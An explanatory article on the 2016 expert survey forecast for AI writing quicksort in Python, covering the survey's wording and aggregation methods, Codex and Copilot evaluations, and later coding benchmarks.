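# The 2016 expert survey forecast of AI writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort

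## What did the 2016 survey ask researchers to forecast?

In 2016 Katja Grace and four collaborators asked several hundred machine learning researchers when AI systems would reach a list of specific abilities. One was writing short, efficient, readable code in the programming language Python for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The published forecast gave even odds of success by 2024, and the plain median answer was 2026. OpenAI's language model Codex wrote code of this sort in 2021, but people who scored the survey disagree about whether it met the conditions as worded.

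### The survey and its respondents

The questionnaire was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, repeated the survey with collaborators in 2022 and 2023. Grace and John Salvatier ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

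Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined their population as everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two leading machine learning meetings. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation email did not mention the survey's content, to avoid drawing more replies from people with strong views on AI. The welcome page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives an estimated time of 12 minutes, and the closing page offers $250 to every tenth person who finished.

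Four in five of the researchers surveyed did not answer. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and called the differences small. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, against 4,500 for non-respondents, and 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1, so the sample leans a little junior. This probably matters little, because neither citations nor seniority predicted people's answers to the survey's main question, about machines that beat humans at every task.

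The paper acknowledges that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning and not AI as a whole. This limitation is especially relevant to the programming item because getting computers to write programs was already an old research problem in 2016, under names such as program synthesis. Much of that work used logic and search instead of neural networks and appeared at other venues.

The survey contained 32 of these narrow tasks, or milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent received four at random, which kept the survey short but limited each task to a few dozen answers. Thirty-six people answered the Python item. Some estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible (the fixed-probabilities framing). Others estimated the chance that it would be possible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing).

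### The wording of the Python milestone

The task was to "write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". Grace and colleagues specified that the system must write a program that sorts a list, "rather than just being able to sort lists". A neural network that sorts lists itself does not count.

Respondents were to imagine a system "given only" two things to work from. One is a definition of a sorted list, and the other is a handful of example lists shown "undergoing sorting" by the quicksort method. Later scorers disagreed about whether "given only" also limits what the system may have learned from beforehand.

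That is the entire item. It has no length limit for "concise", no speed test for "efficient" and no judge for "human-readable". It also sets no success rate, so it is unclear whether one good program in a hundred attempts would be enough. The task covers "simple algorithms" in the plural, but both conditions are about sorting. To test a system on another problem, such as finding the shortest route through a network, a tester would have to invent the matching specification and examples.

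### How quicksort works

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare devised quicksort in 1959, when he needed to sort the words of Russian sentences alphabetically for a machine translation project. He published it in 1961 in *Algorithm 63, Partition; Algorithm 64, Quicksort; Algorithm 65, Find*.

Quicksort picks one item from the list, the pivot, and puts everything smaller on one side of it and everything else on the other. The pivot is then in its final place. Quicksort repeats the procedure on each side separately, stopping on any side that has one item or none.

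Quicksort can sort the list [3, 6, 1, 5, 2] by using the first item of each list as the pivot. The first pivot is 3, which splits the other items into a smaller group, [1, 2], and a larger group, [6, 5]. In [1, 2], the pivot is 1, and 2 goes to its right. In [6, 5], the pivot is 6, and 5 goes to its left. Reading from left to right gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 6.

In Python this takes seven lines:

```python
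def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x >= pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

The last line is the heart of it. The function calls itself on the two shorter lists and joins the results around the pivot.

Programmers judge a sorting method mainly by how the number of comparisons grows with the length of the list, n. In the example, the first split compares 3 with the four other items, and each of the two remaining pairs takes one more comparison, for a total of six. If the list had already been in order, as [1, 2, 3, 5, 6], the same rule would have split off one item at a time and made 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons.

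How evenly quicksort splits a list makes no noticeable difference for five items but an enormous one for long lists. When the splits are fairly even, each round roughly halves the pieces, so sorting takes about log n rounds. Each round handles at most n items, so the total work is proportional to n log n. When every split is lopsided, there are about n rounds and the total is proportional to n². Taylor University's lecture slides on quicksort give an average of about 2n ln n comparisons and show a worst case in which sorting 15 letters already in alphabetical order takes 105 comparisons. For a million items, the average is about 28 million comparisons and the worst case is about 500 billion. The programming site Real Python explains that serious implementations avoid the worst case by choosing the pivot more carefully, often at random or as the median of the first, middle and last items.

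The natural reading of "efficient" is a program with quicksort's own growth rate, about n log n on average and n² only at worst. The seven lines above pass on that reading, but a strict grader could still object. They build new lists at every step, while Hoare's version swaps items within the original list and needs little extra memory. And if a list of a few thousand numbers is already in order, Python will stop with an error, because the function's calls to itself go deeper than the default limit allows. Fixing either problem makes the program longer, so a grader has to decide how much concision to give up, and the item includes no criterion for that.

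### What the system would have to work from

A full specification of sorting is short:

> List b is a sorted version of list a if b contains the same items as a, each the same number of times, and no item in b is larger than the one after it.

Read strictly, the survey's phrase covers only the second half, what makes a list sorted. A program that returned an empty list for every input would satisfy it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The survey team presumably meant both halves.

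The questionnaire includes no sample of a list "undergoing" quicksort. One plausible format is a series of snapshots:

```text
[3, 6, 1, 5, 2]
[1, 2]  3  [6, 5]
1  [2]  3  [5]  6
1   2   3   5   6
```

The format greatly affects the difficulty. With snapshots like these, a system would have to work out that the first item is the pivot, that the same steps apply to both sides, and that the process ends at single items. A more detailed log, with a line for each comparison and function call, would show most of the program's structure and make the task closer to transcription.

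The examples are also the only part of the item that indicates quicksort. Any correct sorting program meets the specification, including a one-line program that calls Python's built-in `sorted()`, which uses Timsort rather than quicksort. A system that ignored the examples could therefore meet the specification without doing the task the item describes.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents forecast when each task would become feasible, which can be well before anyone does it. The survey defined a task as feasible if at least one of the "best resourced labs" could get it working in less than a year if it chose to try. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

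Asking when a task will become feasible makes sense for researchers, who know more about what is technically possible than about what companies will spend money on. The forecasts are hard to score, though, because nobody can observe the date on which a task becomes feasible. A public demonstration shows only the latest possible date. If a lab starts work in January and has a working system in October, the task was feasible by January at the latest, and it may have been feasible for years before that without anybody trying.

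A lack of demonstrations is only weak evidence that the task was not yet feasible, and it is particularly weak here. Quicksort is in every algorithms textbook, so a well-funded lab had little practical reason to build a system that rediscovers it from a handful of worked examples. The ability could have been within reach for some time before anyone demonstrated it. A scorer has to either use the date of the first convincing demonstration, which can be later than the true date but not earlier, or argue about what the best labs could have built if they had wanted to.

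### Where neural networks stood in 2016

The Python item had no references, but the item just before it in the questionnaire did, and those references are the best guide to what Grace and colleagues regarded as the state of the art. That earlier item described a system that learns to sort lists of numbers "much larger than in any training set used", without being told the form of the solution. The cited papers all concern neural networks, systems whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training. In each case the researchers trained a network to carry out an algorithm, and none of the networks wrote a program in a language like Python.

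One of the survey's references came with the remark that Neural Turing Machines "have not been able to do this", which is fair for much longer lists but too harsh for sorting in general. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network to a readable and writable external memory and trained the combination on inputs paired with correct outputs. In their sorting test, the network received 20 random bit patterns, each with a priority number, and had to return the 16 with the highest priorities in order. It clearly outperformed a standard network without the external memory. When Graves and colleagues examined how it used the memory, it seemed to calculate a storage location directly from each priority and then read the locations in sequence, a method unlike quicksort. Every list in the test had the same length, so the test did not show whether the network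 could sort longer ones.

For this remark, the survey cited a paper on a later variant, *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015). Its network moved along tapes one step at a time and learned where to move by trial and error. It could copy and reverse sequences, but Zaremba and Sutskever listed sorting among the tasks that proved too difficult. The network got reasonable results on sorting, but with what they called an "ad-hoc algorithm" that relied heavily on its controller's memory.

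Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, had much more success generalizing to longer inputs, and the survey used their addition result as its example of the generalization required for sorting. They trained their network, the Neural GPU, on binary addition and multiplication with numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. For each result, they trained 729 versions with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few of those still worked at 2,000 bits. Their one sorting task used lists of only 0s and 1s, which a network can sort by counting the zeros. In November 2016, after the survey had closed, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* reported that the generalization was incomplete and that the network still failed on some highly structured inputs.

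The closest match to the Python item's set-up was in Reed and de Freitas (2015), *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, which also trained a network on examples of lists being sorted. It used bubblesort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. From 1,216 worked examples, 64 for each length from 2 to 20, the network learned to sort lists of up to about 60 single-digit numbers. On longer lists, it miscounted the steps needed. A more standard network, given the same number of examples, failed beyond length 25.

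These worked examples spelled out every call to every subroutine, down to moving a pointer one place to the right, so the network received the structure of the solution along with the data. The same point appears in the survey's item on sorting. Each "program" the network learned was a string of numbers in its memory, which it could run but no programmer could have read or edited. Kaiser and Sutskever mention an earlier attempt to train a network to evaluate simple Python programs, which meant predicting the output of code that somebody else had written.

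## When did researchers expect it to happen?

In 2016, the median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the Python milestone within ten years, or by mid-2026. The result was the same for both versions of the survey question. Seventeen people estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Their median answers, which AI Impacts published in full, were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. Another nineteen people estimated the probability by fixed dates, and their medians were 50% within 10 years, 79% within 20 and 90% within 50.

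The two groups usually agreed less closely than this. Across most of the survey's tasks, AI Impacts found that people gave later forecasts when asked for the probability by a given date than when asked for the date at a given probability. For Python, this difference appears only at high probabilities. The group that named dates gave a 90% chance by year 20, while the group that named probabilities gave 79% by year 20 and 90% by year 50.

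### The spread of the 2016 answers

The respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the range of the 2016 answers next to the results of its own 2019 survey. In each row of the table below, half of the answers lie between the two quartiles.

| 2016 question | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
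|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 2 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance within 20 years | 20% | 45% | 79% | 92% | 100% |
| Chance within 50 years | 40% | 84% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers disagreed widely about whether the task would be feasible within ten years. The median probability was 50%, but most respondents did not give that answer. At least one thought the task was certain to be feasible by then, and at least one gave it no chance.

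The median is also uncertain because only 17 people answered. With that many answers, the standard 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, here 5 to 15 years. If the 17 were a random sample of machine learning researchers, the field's true median could have been anywhere from 2021 to 2031.

Another reason not to rely on the exact figure is that ten is a round number. Of the 32 tasks in AI Impacts' table, 15 have a median of exactly 10 years for a 50% chance that AI could do them. They include writing a top-40 song, beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, and writing quicksort. Respondents did distinguish between tasks, since their medians ranged from 3 years for winning at poker to 50 for publishable mathematics. But they seem to have answered "ten years" for many tasks that they thought were neither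 close nor far away.

The survey also asked about a system that learns to sort lists much longer than those in its training data. The median forecast was 5 years, compared with 10 years for writing the sorting code.

### Why 2024 and 2026 are both quoted

Grace and colleagues give a "median" of 8.2 years for the Python item, which puts it in 2024. AI Impacts explains that this "median" is the point at which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's estimate.

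Each respondent supplied only three points, so Grace and colleagues had to fill in the rest. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, a standard curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. The chance that the event has happened within t years is

> F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The shape k controls how the probability bunches together, and the scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 100%. For each person, Grace and colleagues used the k and θ that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. They then averaged all the curves year by year, mixing the two framings because they found no clear guidance on which was more accurate.

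The average of the respondents' probability curves can reach 50% before the middle respondent's curve does. Suppose three people put the chance of success by year 8 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the aggregate forecast is 8 years, but the middle person is still at 40%, and both that person and the most sceptical one would name a later date. A confident early answer raises the average a lot, but it affects the median only by falling on the early side.

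The Python item seems to follow this pattern. Both figures are correct. The raw median of 2026 describes a typical respondent, while the aggregate forecast of 2024 describes the group's pooled beliefs and gives extra weight to people who were sure.

Zhang and colleagues combined the same 36 answers in yet another way and got 2031. They took the median of everyone's shapes and, separately, the median of everyone's scales, and drew one curve from the two numbers. They chose this method because earlier research had found it more accurate and because extreme answers affect it less. It has an odd side effect, though. Imagine three forecasters with these curves:

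| Forecaster | Shape | Scale | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 6.9 years |
| B | 4 | 2 | 7.3 years |
| C | 3 | 6 | 16 years |

The middle shape is 3 and the middle scale is 6, so the combined curve is the same as C's. The group forecast is therefore 16 years, even though two of the three respondents expected about 7. Something similar probably happened with the Python answers, because 15 years is well beyond the median in either framing.

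### The implied chance of success by mid-2021

Codex appeared in the summer of 2021, five years after the survey. The respondents weren't asked directly how likely they thought the milestone was within only five years, so that probability has to be estimated from a curve.

If one person had given the raw medians of 3, 10 and 20 years as their answers, a gamma curve with a shape of about 2.5 and a scale of about 4.6 years would fit them fairly well. That curve gives a 10% chance by 3.7 years, 50% by 10 years and 90% by 21 years, which implies a chance of about 18% by mid-2021.

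In Zhang and colleagues' recalculation, the averaged curve reaches 25% in early 2019 and 50% in late 2024, and a straight line between those points gives about 35% for mid-2021. The curve built from median shapes and scales gives roughly 9%. Depending on the method, the same answers therefore make the 2021 date look mildly or considerably surprising. The 35% figure better represents the published forecast of 8.2 years, since both come from the same method.

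### The Metaculus question

A public forecast on a related subject also centred on 2026. The question *When will programs write programs for us?* opened on 31 December 2016 on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. The median forecast was 16 November 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2023 to July 2032. The question resolved with a date of 7 July 2021, and the 170 forecasters had collectively given less than a 25% chance to a date that early.

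This forecast may not be independent confirmation of the survey, because the question's title covers a much wider range of achievements than writing quicksort from a specification and examples. It could refer to anything from completing a line of code to building an application on request. The two forecasts are comparable only if the criteria for resolving the question resemble the survey's conditions, and their shared year may be a coincidence.

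Forecasting stayed open until 1 January 2020, and the November 2026 median appears to be the final one. If so, the forecasters had three more years of evidence than the 2016 respondents, and their median should be compared with the 2019 survey rather than the 2016 one.

The resolution date is also the day OpenAI posted its paper on Codex, which makes Codex the likely reason for the resolution.

### The 2019 survey

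Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about the Python task, mostly in September and October 2019. The group was drawn from people who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 34 of them answered the question. The task description was almost unchanged and kept the words "given only", but Zhang and colleagues asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas the 2016 question was when it would be feasible.

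This made the forecasts easier to score, but it also made the event harder to reach because a lab has to want to do the work and then announce it. If researchers gave an earlier date in 2019, that would therefore be good evidence that they had become more optimistic, while a later date could mean they had become more pessimistic or were just allowing for the delay before a lab published the result.

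Did the date get earlier or later? It depends on how one combines the answers:

| Method and survey | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of curves, 2016 | 2019.2 | 2024.7 | 2036.5 |
| Average of curves, 2019 | 2022.8 | 2027.6 | 2036.0 |
| Median shape and scale, 2016 | 2025.4 | 2031.4 | 2039.6 |
| Median shape and scale, 2019 | 2024.9 | 2028.3 | 2033.0 |

Between the two surveys, the forecast moved later by about three years under Grace and colleagues' averaging method, but earlier by about three years under the method Zhang and colleagues preferred. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the Python item among the 13 of 18 repeated milestones that moved closer. This is weak evidence of any change in opinion, because when they randomly reassigned answers between the two surveys, gaps at least as large as the real one appeared 47% of the time.

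The raw answers from 2019 are no more decisive. Eleven people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their median answers were 5, 10 and 15 years. One of them put the 50% chance 100 years away. The other 23 gave probabilities, with medians of 8% within one year, 40% within five and 70% within ten. Their medians passed 50% between 2024 and 2029, while the first group's reached it in 2029. People asked for dates usually give earlier forecasts than people asked for probabilities. The reversal here is probably due to chance, because the first group was so small.

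Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the original 2016 respondents, and six of them forecast the Python item both times. Their averaged forecast moved from 2024.6 to 2026.8. These figures are close enough to the main results to be confused with them, but they cover only those six people, not the 2019 sample.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts and its collaborators kept the Python question in their 2022 and 2023 surveys. The code-writing model Codex already existed by then, but respondents still typically gave a future date. The writer Scott Alexander gives the 2022 survey's median as 2025, while Benjamin Todd's review of expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, gives about 2027 for the 2022 survey and 2025 for the 2023 survey.

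The two figures for 2022 may both be right. The choice of method moved the 2016 result by as much as seven years, so a gap of two years is unremarkable. The 2025 figure may be a raw median, and the 2027 figure may be the year when an averaged curve reaches 50%. Averaging made the 2016 forecast earlier, but it can also make a forecast later. If three people put the chance by a certain year at 90%, 55% and 0%, the middle answer is above 50% but the average is only 48%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later. A group would produce this kind of gap if most people expected the event very soon and a minority expected a long wait.

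By either figure, researchers in 2022 expected the milestone in three to five years. Codex had already been writing short Python programs on request for about a year.

### Why the later answers were still in the future

Alexander suggests that respondents habitually name the same number of years, whatever the date. The first two surveys support him. The median among people naming dates was 10 years in both 2016 and 2019, and the averaged forecast was 8.2 years away in the first survey and 7.8 in the next. The cluster of 15 tasks at exactly 10 years is further evidence of habit. The pattern broke in 2022, when the same habit would have produced a date around 2030, not 2025 or 2027. By 2023 the distance had shrunk to about two years. Respondents did react to what had happened, but not enough to put the milestone at zero years away.

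Respondents who knew about Codex might have hesitated to answer zero because the question implied that the task was still open. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, left poker out of the 2019 survey because a program had already beaten top human players. Respondents who still found Python on the list could reasonably have concluded that the survey team had something harder in mind. The answer format allowed zero, at least in the earlier surveys. In 2016 a respondent gave zero years for even odds on assembling Lego, and in 2019 a respondent did so for finding a serious software vulnerability. This explanation therefore relies on politeness or caution, and the medians don't show how common either was.

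Some respondents in 2022 may not have known what Codex could do. A specialist in optimization theory, for example, had no particular need to try a coding assistant. Even people who followed these milestones closely did not treat the matter as settled. In June 2022, Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones, Atari games and poker, as achieved by the start of that year. They suggested that recent language models might already manage others, such as history essays and factual questions, but their examples did not include the Python milestone. Ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for 2023, because by then 100 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which could write programs, and few authors at machine learning conferences are likely to have missed it.

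A strict reading of the conditions fits the 2023 answers better, because respondents who thought that training on public code broke the rules would still have objected after becoming more familiar with language models. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one scorer reports that he and a colleague at first disagreed about the Python item, and quotes the condition that begins "given only". Respondents could have disagreed over the same words. However, on Todd's figures, the forecast moved two years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Better models trained on more public code should not have changed strict readers' forecasts, so strict readings cannot account for all of the late answers.

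Part of the delay may also come from how answers are recorded and combined. The scale stops at zero, so a respondent can say that a task is many years away but not that it became feasible last year. Errors therefore only push the combined forecast later. If 45% of respondents think the task is already feasible and the rest expect it in five years or more, the median is at least five years.

Individual answers would separate these explanations better than medians can. If respondents answered out of habit, their answers should cluster at round numbers such as 5 and 10 years. If they distrusted the question, the cluster should be at one or two years. If some read the question strictly, answers should split between zero and much later, because someone who took "given only" to exclude training on existing code could have used Codex every day and still thought the task was years away.

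## How well did Codex and later models write simple algorithms?

By July 2021, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, was producing short, correct quicksort programs, but also many wrong ones. In the most direct test, *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2022) found that about one in six of Copilot's quicksort suggestions was correct. The evidence on the milestone's other requirements is less complete, because OpenAI's test of Codex measured only whether programs gave the right answers.

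### How Codex worked

Codex is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. It can continue a text by repeating this prediction. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained OpenAI's GPT models on Python from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They collected Python files from 54 million public projects in May 2020 and kept 159 gigabytes after removing files that were probably machine-generated or had very long lines.

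A programmer starts a function by writing a line with its name and inputs, usually followed by a plain-English description called a docstring, and Codex generates the rest of the code. Codex picks each piece partly at random, so the same opening can produce many different programs, some right and some wrong.

Chen and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model, from 12 million to 12 billion parameters (the network's numerical weights). They were surprised that models first trained on ordinary text ended up no better at code than models trained only on code, though the first group learned faster. They suggest that the earlier training didn't improve the final results because the code collection was so large.

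GitHub (2021) opened a limited preview of Copilot on 29 June, eight days before the Codex paper appeared. OpenAI (2021) began offering developers an improved Codex through an API on 10 August. Copilot ran on a separate production version of Codex, so tests of Copilot are evidence about a model closely related to those in the paper.

### The HumanEval test

Chen and colleagues wrote a new set of 164 Python problems, HumanEval, by hand, because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. One problem asks for sorting:

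```python
def unique(l: list):
    """Return sorted unique elements in a list
    >>> unique([5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123])
    [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]
    """
```

The line with arrows is an example call, and the line below it is the expected result. In the copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the reference solution is one line, `return sorted(list(set(l)))`, which removes duplicates and calls Python's built-in sort. The only test for this problem is the example in the description. Four of the first 38 problems involve sorting a list, and all four reference solutions use the built-in sort. A model could therefore do well on HumanEval without being able to write a sorting algorithm.

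The scores use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs from the model is correct. Chen and colleagues generated n programs for a problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

> pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only incorrect programs. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the result is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 choices, and 21 of them contain only incorrect programs, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Treating each program as having a 30% chance of success would instead give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and Chen and colleagues show that this method gives results that are too low on average. They used 200 programs per problem and averaged the results over all the problems.

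| Model | 1 program | 10 programs | 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved none of the problems. GPT-J, an openly available model, was trained on text that was 8% GitHub code. A Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters did slightly better than GPT-J, which suggests that concentrated training on code accounted for much of the difference between the models. The paper's abstract reports that the largest model solved 70.2% of the problems with 100 programs per problem, but its results table gives 72.3%.

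Chen and colleagues also trained a version called Codex-S on about 50,000 further problems from programming contests and open-source projects. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems when it wrote one program for each, and 77.5% when it wrote 100. Achieving the second result in practice requires tests that can identify a correct program. When they instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%.

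GitHub reported similar figures for Copilot, which correctly filled in a blanked-out function 43% of the time on the first try and 57% of the time within ten tries, according to Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the Unfulfilled Promises of an Artificial Intelligence Future* (2021).

These averages cover problems of very different difficulty. The largest Codex model had a 90% chance of writing a correct function to add one to every number in a list, but a 0.5% chance of writing one to decode text from a simple code. The 29% average is therefore a poor guide to how well the model could write quicksort, which has to be tested separately.

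### Copilot's attempts at quicksort

On 13 July 2021, two weeks after the preview opened, GitHub user timkofu (2021) posted a Python quicksort labelled as Copilot's work. It is almost identical to the seven-line version in the first section. The post is good evidence that Copilot could produce the program, but it doesn't show how often Copilot did so, which lines the user typed, or whether Copilot made other suggestions first.

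Moradi Dakhel and colleagues measured how often Copilot could correctly write eight sorting algorithms from a standard textbook. They described each algorithm in their own words, to make it harder for Copilot to succeed by repeating a memorized answer, and gave the files unrelated names in case Copilot used them as clues. For each algorithm they asked three times and collected up to ten suggestions each time, then repeated the procedure 30 days later. A correct program had to pass tests and use the algorithm described, so a call to Python's built-in sort counted as wrong.

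| Algorithm | Correct, first trial | Correct, 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 100% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 100% | 0% |
| Bucket sort | 86% | 0% |
| Merge sort | 33% | 0% |
| Quicksort | 17% | 17% |
| Selection sort | 14% | 13% |
| Radix sort | 10% | 0% |
| Heapsort | 0% | 9% |

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report averages of 51% and 35% correct for the two trials, but these leave out every algorithm for which Copilot gave no correct answer. Counting those as zero lowers the averages to 45% and 17%. The figure for each algorithm comes from at most 30 suggestions, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 100% to 0% on bubble sort. GitHub may have changed the product between the trials.

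One wrong answer was a sorting program that could easily look right. It puts the items from alternating positions into two groups, sorts each group with the built-in function and joins them. Given [3, 6, 1, 5, 2], it makes the groups [3, 1, 2] and [6, 5] and by luck returns the correct order, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6. Given [2, 1], it returns the list unchanged.

The survey didn't specify how often the code had to be correct, so it is unclear whether a one-in-six success rate is good enough. If the suggestions were independent, a set of ten would contain at least one correct quicksort about 84% of the time. The real figure was probably lower, because Copilot often produced near-copies of the same program. A programmer who could recognize quicksort would usually have found a usable version after a few requests, while a beginner might have accepted a faulty one.

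### Concision, efficiency and readability

The correct programs were concise. Both timkofu's version and the one that Moradi Dakhel and colleagues print use the compact textbook form.

The programs were also efficient on typical inputs. The user timkofu timed the Copilot program on random lists of numbers, and its running time grew roughly as the list's length to the power 1.1. At around 10,000 items, n log n grows at about that rate, so the timing fits a working quicksort. The test didn't include the worst case, a list already in order, where this program has the same weaknesses as the seven-line version. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues checked running times by reading the code, and in both trials they found at least one correct quicksort with the best growth rate for the algorithm.

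Efficiency was a bigger problem on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on APPS, a set of 5,000 test problems in the style of coding contests, with a limit of three seconds per test. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 25.0% of the introductory problems, or 27.8% if programs that were merely too slow also counted. The figures for interview-level problems were 3.7% and 7.9%, so for more than half of the ones it could otherwise solve, none of its programs was fast enough. Quicksort mostly avoids this problem because the algorithm's definition specifies the efficient method.

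The Copilot quicksorts printed in these studies are easy to follow, with names such as "pivot", "less" and "greater", though no one in the studies asked programmers to rate their readability. For other programs, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code, so a lower score means simpler code. In an exercise on sorting people by age, they show a Copilot program that scored 1 and a student's program that scored 4.13. They chose this example as an illustration, and it doesn't represent an average. They also found needlessly complicated Copilot code, including functions that were never used in a program for a task on tree-shaped data.

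The same study compared Copilot with students on five assignments from a Python course. Copilot's first suggestions were correct 52% of the time, and about 35% of all its suggestions were correct, compared with 59% of the students' submissions. One assignment asked for the few largest numbers in a list and banned Python's built-in sorting functions. All five of Copilot's first suggestions for it passed, but the tests checked only the output and could have missed a program that used those functions. Copilot's mistakes were often small. An automatic repair tool fixed 95% of its faulty programs, compared with 89% of the students'.

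### Working from a specification and examples

None of these tests gave the system the same information as the survey item. The program that timkofu posted has the algorithm's name in a comment and in the function name. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues described the steps in their prompts. For selection sort, for example, they explained that the function should repeatedly find the smallest remaining item. Under the survey's conditions, a system would have to infer the steps from examples. HumanEval comes somewhat closer, since many of its descriptions include examples, but these show only inputs and outputs.

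Some evidence suggests that Codex made limited use of the examples in task descriptions. On introductory APPS problems, a single attempt succeeded 4.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues then generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed the three examples in the description. A program from this filtered group was correct 22.8% of the time. The gain came from running the code against the examples, which Codex could not do by itself.

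Codex also had trouble following a series of steps. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks from 13 simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character. Each operation added to the description cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can combine two steps can normally combine five. Codex also confused variables. When asked to subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, it changed only `x`. Codex could therefore have more trouble writing an unfamiliar algorithm from step-by-step instructions than a familiar one from its name. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes Codex as strong on text processing but less suited to complex algorithms.

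Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote more buggy code when a new problem followed three solutions with subtle bugs than when it followed three correct solutions. This difference was greater for larger models, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. They attribute the effect of the buggy examples to the training objective, which rewards code that resembles what came before it, whatever its quality. They also judged that a strong student finishing an introductory course would solve more problems than their largest model, despite having seen far less code.

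### Later models

Models largely solved HumanEval within three years. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems with one program per problem, and by mid-2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 90%. OpenAI had retired the original Codex models by then and later reused the name for coding agents, which can edit files and run programs on their own.

Researchers moved to larger tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark of 500 problems that users or developers had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent has to find the relevant code in a project and change it so that the project's tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because models had increasingly seen the problems in training. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also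 rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Passing tests was also a poor guide to quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, cautions that, unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

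*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would accept the code, with correctness as a minimum. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check each change, and a maintainer's checklist covers matters such as style, the project's conventions and damage to existing features.

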